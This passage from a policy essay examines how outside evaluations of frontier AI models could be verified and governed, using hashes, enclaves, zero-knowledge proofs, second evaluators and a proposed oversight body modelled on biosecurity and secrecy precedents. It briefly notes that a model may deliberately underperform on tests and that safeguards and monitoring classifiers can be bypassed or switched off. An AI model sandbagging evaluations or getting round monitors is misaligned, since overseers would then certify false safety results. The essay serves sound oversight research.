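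FlashProve can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens (about 750 words), so it couldn't cover the long jobs that AI agents do. It hides the weights from the person asking, but the company sees the question because it has to run the model to make the proof, so an evaluator with secret questions would still need an enclave.

Even a valid proof shows only that the committed weights produced a particular reply. It doesn't show that an evaluator tested those weights, unless the evaluator recorded the same commitment at the time. *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that if evaluators did this routinely, users could tell when a company had modified its model and the old results no longer applied. The proof also doesn't cover the filters around the model, so OpenAI could switch off the classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6 while it writes and the proof would still pass.

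The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used computer-checked proofs to confirm the main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The part of the program that creates proofs hasn't been checked this way. This mainly puts the company at risk, because a fault there could leak its weights, whereas a fault in the part that verifies proofs could lead the public to accept a false claim. The release includes a slower verifier with stronger guarantees, which would be better for a legal dispute.

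### A second evaluator who reports only a verdict

Hashes and enclaves cannot confirm expert judgements. For example, SecureBio's biologists judged that the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift". To confirm this, a second team of biologists can review the same transcripts and publish only whether it agrees.

The second team shouldn't know the first team's conclusion when it forms its own. Both teams could reach a verdict on each of a set of specific claims, publish commitments that lock in their verdicts without revealing them, and then reveal the verdicts at the same time, so neither could copy the other. Specific claims are important because a statement that the second team "broadly agrees" could hide a disagreement about the most important finding.

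Agreement between the two teams is stronger evidence if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each team gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are wrong only about 1% of the time when they agree. But if half of each team's mistakes come from something in the shared material that misleads both, they are wrong about 6% of the time when they agree.

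A second evaluator reading the transcripts from the easier version of OpenAI's virology test would have agreed that o3 was no better than its predecessor. Only SecureBio's harder version revealed the difference. The second evaluator should therefore be free to ask for other material and to run at least a few tests of its own, and it should report when a company refuses.

Publishing only the word "disagree" would give the public little information. The two teams could at least say which claim they disagree about and whether the second team thinks the risk is higher or lower. These details would rarely help an attacker. A third evaluator could then examine the disputed claim.

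Every extra team is another possible source of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly with an auditor. Such a system could run inside an enclave, read everything, release only a verdict and then have its memory wiped. But somebody has to choose the model and write its instructions, and a critic would have good reason to distrust a model built by the company under review.

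### True proofs of the wrong claim

For GPT-5.6 Sol, an overseer could use these tools as follows. Nobody has yet done so.

| Claim | Tool | What a successful check would establish | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio hasn't altered its full report | Published hash | The text matches the one SecureBio committed to | Whether the report is right |
| The model scored 68% on niche biology | Secure enclave | This model got 68% on these questions with this scoring program | Whether the questions test what a weapon-maker needs to know |
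| Customers get the model that evaluators tested | Zero-knowledge proofs | The tested weights produced every answer that somebody checked | Whether the filters were on, and what happened in unchecked answers |
| The railfree variant gives experts meaningful help | Second evaluator | Another team reached the same verdict | Whether both teams missed something |

The last column contains many of the things people argue about. An enclave could correctly certify that the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to help evade DNA screening, even though the railfree variant usually succeeds. If evaluators try too few methods, or a model deliberately does badly on a test, the enclave will certify a score that is too low. No proof can settle whether a risk is acceptable, because two people who accept that a model adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe can still disagree about releasing it.

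A company can also commit to a number and then prove that the number is below some limit without revealing it. Anthropic could have backed up its claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" this way without showing readers how close to 2 its private estimate was.

### Whether critics would accept a proof

Rights groups would have good reason to reject a proof offered in place of an explanation. Even if Idaho had proved cryptographically that it applied the same formula to every Medicaid claimant, claimants still couldn't have found the faults in the data behind the formula.

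The same groups might find enclaves very useful for their own tests. A group that suspects a hiring model of discrimination could submit hundreds of pairs of applications, with each pair identical except for the applicant's name. The company couldn't adjust the model to the test and wouldn't see personal details in the applications. Unlike researchers who use fake accounts, however, the group would need the company's cooperation.

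There is some precedent for civil-society support. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes work by the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, online services and civil-society organisations against extremist content. In 2023 its project with OpenMined gave outside researchers privacy-protecting access to the video platform Dailymotion, and there were similar projects at Twitter and LinkedIn. Those pilots let outsiders study systems they otherwise couldn't, so civil-society groups would probably be less supportive of a company that offered a proof so that it could publish less.

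Academics would welcome secret questions that can't leak into training data, but they would also want to know whether the questions are good. If only the evaluator sees them, nobody else can spot errors in the answer key. The evaluator could let an independent specialist inspect the whole set, and could publish harmless questions once it has replaced them. Academics also learn a lot from unexpected failures, which they can't see in a single score.

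Very few people in either group could check an attestation themselves. Participants in the 2024 pilot asked for an indicator as simple as a web browser's padlock for secure sites. Until one exists, a rights group would need a technical adviser it trusts. One adviser may be enough if the enclave's software is fully open, because anyone can then rebuild it and compare hashes, and a single honest expert who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation and expects the research to inform voluntary standards, which could make the adviser's job easier.

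Both groups could reasonably accept a proof instead of hazardous test questions or a dangerous model's weights, since they have little use for the questions and good reasons to fear careless handling of the weights. They would be more likely to accept it if they could also choose some of the claims to be proved. A company that chooses its own claims will offer to prove that its estimate is below 2, while a critic would ask for proof that it is below 1.5.

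## Setting up a body that includes both groups

Someone has to settle disputes over redactions, deadlines and the claims a developer must prove. Rights groups would have little reason to trust a panel made up only of biosecurity specialists, and biosecurity groups would have little reason to trust one made up only of open-source advocates. One body could include both, but it would still have to reach decisions. Governments have faced similar problems with flu research, chemical plants, secret evidence and classified records, and overseers can learn at least as much from their mistakes as from their successes.

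### The bird flu papers

In October 2011, couriers delivered two unpublished manuscripts to members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government on research that people could misuse. The manuscripts, from teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, described how to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 59% of known human cases had been fatal.

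NSABB had 22 voting members, with backgrounds in biology, medicine, national security and law. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The members were unanimous, as they wrote in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government accepted the advice and promised a secure way to share the details.

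It never built one, and WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains one reason. Basic research is normally exempt from controls on exporting weapons technology, but only while researchers share it openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost that exemption by agreeing to limit access. Foreign experts at NSABB's next meeting could read the papers only under special export licences, and they had to hand back their paper copies. Freedom-of-information laws in other countries were another obstacle, and officials feared that countries such as Indonesia would stop sharing virus samples if the United States seemed to be withholding the results. In February 2012, 22 experts at a World Health Organization meeting, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed that redaction wasn't viable for these papers.

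When NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, it therefore had to recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, because his viruses didn't appear to be both highly lethal and airborne. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous mutations, and that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The minority thought the airborne viruses seemed as lethal as the original strain, and that flu surveillance was too poor to make much use of the data soon. Both sides wanted a system for sharing such research selectively.

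When the board reversed its vote, it had new evidence and the option it originally chose was no longer available, so the reversal doesn't show that the first vote was wrong. The acting chair and several other members still said afterwards that controlled access would have been best.

Some board members also objected to the procedure. Board member Michael Osterholm wrote that the March meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred" and that its speakers gave a one-sided picture. Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) denied this and said he hadn't suggested any speakers to her office, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). But NIH ran the board, had funded both studies and funded some board members' research. One of those members, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had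 crossed his mind, though he said he voted according to his conscience. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that he had too little time to assess data he first saw at the meeting.

### Reading rooms for chemical accidents

US chemical plants have to estimate how far a toxic cloud could spread in a bad accident and how many people live in its path. In the late 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) planned to put these estimates online. Neighbours and campaigners wanted them published, but security officials and the chemical industry warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets.

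Congress stopped online publication with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). Under rules issued in August 2000, the government opened 55 supervised reading rooms around the country, according to the EPA. Visitors can take notes but can't photocopy or remove documents. They can read documents on up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as on any plants that could affect the area where they live or work.

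This works reasonably well for a resident worried about a nearby plant, provided she can get to a reading room, but it is nearly useless for comparing plants nationally. About 12,000 plants file these plans, so someone reading ten a month would need 100 years to read them all. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the EPA to give fuller access to qualified researchers, including those from industry and public-interest groups, as long as they don't publish the scenarios.

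The monthly limit makes it hard to search for the worst target, but does little to stop an attacker who has already picked one. Similarly, someone reading about a dangerous biological method might need only one page of notes. Reading rooms open to everyone are therefore a bad place for such a method, but a room for vetted researchers could hold evidence that is less dangerous or mainly commercial.

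### Cleared advocates in secret hearings

British courts sometimes hear evidence against a person who isn't allowed to see it. Since 1997, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate has been able to read the evidence and argue for the excluded person. Parliament created the role for immigration cases involving national security and extended it to ordinary civil claims in 2013.

The main criticism is that after reading the secret evidence, the advocate can't discuss the case with the person she is defending unless the court permits it. If the evidence places him at a meeting in Leeds, she can't ask where he was that day. In 2005 the senior judge Lord Bingham compared the work to taking "blind shots at a hidden target". In 2011 special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair and also had practical problems, such as how hard it was to call their own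 experts. The government replied that without closed hearings it would have to drop or settle some cases that a court ought to decide.

The courts have softened the rule about secrecy. In 2009 the House of Lords held that a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted his movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. Lawyers call a summary of this information a gist.

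The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015, it has been able to appoint outsiders with security clearances to argue for privacy and civil liberties, mainly on new or significant legal questions. Critics object that the judges largely decide when to appoint one, that the outsiders take no part in most routine applications, and that they have no right to appeal themselves. The court heard from no outside advocate when it considered applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications.

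A rights group on an AI oversight body would differ from a terrorism suspect because it wouldn't know secret facts that could disprove an evaluator's report. It would, however, know which questions it wanted answered. Its nominee would also have a vote, which neither kind of advocate has. She would still need to consult the group, or she would have to guess what it wanted her to ask.

### Appeals against classification

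Anyone can ask a US agency to review a classified document for release. If the agency refuses or takes too long, the requester can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff, with a CIA member for cases involving CIA information. They decide by majority vote, so no single agency can block a release, but an agency's head has 60 days to appeal a decision to the President.

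The first two rows below come from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). The third comes from the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which runs the panel's staff.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld |
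|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 998 (32%) | 1,367 (43%) | 803 (25%) |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 (25%) | 25 (28%) | 41 (47%) |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 (61%) | 6 (18%) | 7 (21%) |

Over its first 23 years, the panel at least partly overturned agencies' decisions on three in four documents. All its members are government officials, so this suggests that insiders can judge secrecy well when the secret belongs mostly to somebody else. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of all secrets are unjustified, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal and many of the documents are decades old.

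The panel is slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, which left about 1,200 waiting. At that pace it would take about 50 years to clear the backlog. In August 2026 it released 38 documents, the newest from 1975, in an appeal that, judging by its number, dates from 2008.

ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) acknowledges that more than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their own deadlines. Under new procedures the panel can send those cases back, but an agency that ignored a request for a year then gets another year to answer it. A more promising part of the reform requires agencies to apply each ruling to similar documents. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found that its example had little effect on some agencies'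 habits.

### What the charter should settle

A body for AI could have eight members. Safety and biosecurity organisations would nominate three, and rights groups, academics and open-source advocates another three. Those six would agree on two technical specialists. No member could have income from a developer or from a company with a large stake in a developer's success, such as a chipmaker. To avoid NSABB's dependence on NIH, a legislature could fund the body through a levy on developers and set the budget several years ahead.

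The body would need legal power to obtain evaluation reports and order their publication. Its secure room, and any exemptions it needs from export controls and public-records laws, should be in place before the first report arrives. Without a statute, developers could agree by contract to accept the body's decisions, but they could refuse to renew the contract after a few decisions went against them.

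All eight members should have clearance to read the reports. Classified material requires a government check, but that check lets officials keep out critics, so the body should run its own check on members' finances and security habits for everything else. A group whose nominee fails could name someone else, and the body would publish the number of rejections.

Cleared members should be free to discuss a case with their organisations, except for hazardous, commercial and private details specified in a written list. Before each vote, the organisations would receive a summary of the report and could send back questions. After the vote, each member could publish her vote and her reasons. A security officer employed by the body would have five working days to remove anything on the list, and the developer would have no say in what is removed.

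With eight members, some votes will tie. Under the earlier rules on sorting and delay, a tie would keep information restricted if it could help someone make a pathogen, and would lead to publication of most other information. Whoever decides whether a page is labeled biologically hazardous could then decide the result of a tied vote. The body should therefore adopt a list of hazardous subjects before it sees any report, and have its two specialists apply the list to each page before the debate. If they disagree, the page should count as hazardous until a third specialist has read it.

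Appeals would go to a panel of three people who took no part in the decision, such as a retired judge, a biologist and an expert on public records. The developer, the evaluator or any two members could appeal within seven days, and nobody would publish the disputed pages in the meantime. The panel would have 30 days to decide. If it missed that deadline, an order to publish harmless or commercial material would take effect automatically. Hazardous material would stay restricted, but the panel would have to publicly explain the delay to the legislature.

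Every restriction should expire, normally after a year, but after six months if it resulted from a tie. Each quarter, the body should publish the number of pages it received, the number developers asked it to withhold, and the number it withheld and on what grounds. It should also publish the number of ties, overdue reviews and successful appeals. ISCAP's figures are embarrassing largely because the government publishes them, and a body that published nothing could build up the same backlog unnoticed.

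### A 120-page report arrives

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 5 April 2027 and run it on its own servers. An outside evaluator finds that, without safeguards, the model crosses the developer's biological threshold by giving novices meaningful help in making a known pathogen. The evaluator delivers a 120-page report on Monday 1 March.

That day, the body announces that it has received a 120-page biological evaluation. It names the developer and the evaluator and gives the date of its decision, but does not disclose the result. The evaluator publishes a hash of the report so that others can detect any later changes.

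By 8 March all eight members have read the report in a secure room, without phones or copies. The evaluator recommends withholding 44 pages, at least for a while. The developer asks to withhold those pages and 27 more, of which 14 contain commercial details and 13 explain how it set its threshold.

On 9 March the nominating organisations receive a two-page gist. It leaves out anything that would be dangerous if leaked, because a gist will eventually leak. A rights group asks whether the developer set its threshold before or after seeing the results. An open-source group suspects that the elicitation techniques described as new are already public. To check, the body asks a researcher who hasn't seen the report to spend a week searching the literature. She finds the techniques described on eight of the report's 14 pages about elicitation.

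The members vote on 23 March:

| Pages | Content | Votes to publish or restrict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | Outline of the methods, scores, uncertainty, and how the developer set its threshold | 8–0 to publish | Publish on 30 March |
| 14 | Commercial details | 6–2 for a compromise | Publish 10 pages on 30 March, with ranges instead of exact figures, and withhold 4 |
| 12 | Prompts that got past the safeguards | 8–0 to publish after a repair | Publish on 31 March, 30 days after the developer learned of them |
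| 8 | Elicitation techniques that are already public | 7–1 to publish | Publish on 30 March |
| 6 | New elicitation techniques | 4–4 | Restrict until 23 September, but let vetted researchers read them in a secure room |
| 18 | Dangerous transcripts and test questions | 8–0 to restrict | Restrict until 23 March 2028 |

The developer appeals over the ten commercial pages, so only 70 pages come out on 30 March. It also asks for three more weeks to repair its safeguards. The body agrees and announces the new date, 21 April. It has no power to stop the model's release on 5 April, but customers and legislators can see that the repair won't be finished by then.

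The 12 pages of prompts are published on 21 April. On 29 April the appeal panel allows the developer to withhold two of the ten commercial pages, and the other eight are published. The public then has 90 pages, while 30 remain withheld, six of them commercial and 24 hazardous. In September the members find that another laboratory has published techniques covering four of the six restricted elicitation pages. They vote 6–2 to release those four, which brings the public total to 94, and renew the restriction on the other two until March 2028.

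| Step | Safety organisations | Advocates of openness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, 1 March | Keep the result private for now, but can't hide that the report exists | Know what to ask about and when to expect an answer, but have to wait for the result |
| Reading, 1–8 March | Avoid having copies on members' computers, but have to let critics of secrecy read everything | Have three nominees who see all 120 pages, but those nominees can't repeat the details |
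| Gist, 9 March | Get outside questions without revealing a method, but accept that the overall result may leak | Can influence the investigation, but from a two-page summary |
| Vote, 23 March | Keep 24 hazardous pages restricted, but let eight pages gather techniques that were scattered through the literature | Get the main findings before the model's release, but lose six pages on a tie |
| Extension and appeal, to 29 April | Get time for a repair, but have to accept that the prompts will become public | Get 20 more pages, but some weeks late and without two they had won |
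| Review, 23 September | Keep two pages restricted, but have to argue for secrecy again | Get four more pages, but six months after the first vote |

### Capture, deadlock, leaks and lost trust

A developer might try to influence the two specialists first, since they hold the deciding votes. But the nominated members could be captured too. A company that sells chips for open models could fund a friendly "openness" group, and a developer of closed models could fund a safety group. The income rule should cover a nominating organisation's large donors as well as its nominee. Publishing members' votes would make each seat contestable, as Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, because a rights group could see when its nominee kept siding with the developer and decline to renew her term. But the group shouldn't be able to remove her over a single vote, or she couldn't safely change her mind after reading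 the evidence.

Ties could be common. If each side's three nominees always vote together and the specialists vote independently, each equally likely to go either way, half the votes will be ties. If the specialists agree 80% of the time, the share falls to 20%. The default rule decides ties, but it also gives one side an advantage. On hazardous biology, safety members need only four votes to keep something secret, while their opponents need five to publish it. On most other subjects the advantage is reversed. The shorter expiry date doesn't remove this advantage, but it gives the losing side another chance fairly soon. One side could also walk out, so any five members should be able to decide a case after proper notice.

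Giving fewer people access would reduce leaks, but members without access would have to vote on their colleagues' description of the material. Suppose eight members, four staff and the three appeal judges read everything, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious leak in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 7%. If only four of the members and two of the staff read the 18 most dangerous pages, the chance of a leak from those pages is about 3%. Voting on a description is reasonable for transcripts that nobody wants to publish, but it would be a mistake for the disputed elicitation techniques, where members need to judge the evidence themselves. If something leaks, people may blame the advocates of openness first. An independent investigator with access to the room's reading logs should handle the case, because a developer could use an accusation to get rid of a critic.

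Even an honest and careful member could lose the trust of the people she represents. If she votes to restrict 18 pages that her organisation will never see, she can tell its members only that she read them and found them dangerous. Ian Macdonald, a British barrister, resigned as a special advocate in 2004 because he thought his role gave false legitimacy to the indefinite detention of terrorism suspects. A rights advocate might worry that her presence on the body would make a developer's secrecy look respectable.

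She could show her organisation the published counts. In the invented case, the developer asked to withhold 71 pages, and by the end of April the body was withholding 30. She could also point to the 13 pages about the threshold, which answered her organisation's question. If the body kept outvoting her, she should be able to resign and say why, as long as she didn't reveal the hazardous details. Some organisations will probably still refuse to nominate anyone. They would lose their influence over the votes but could still campaign against the body, using its published votes and counts as evidence.
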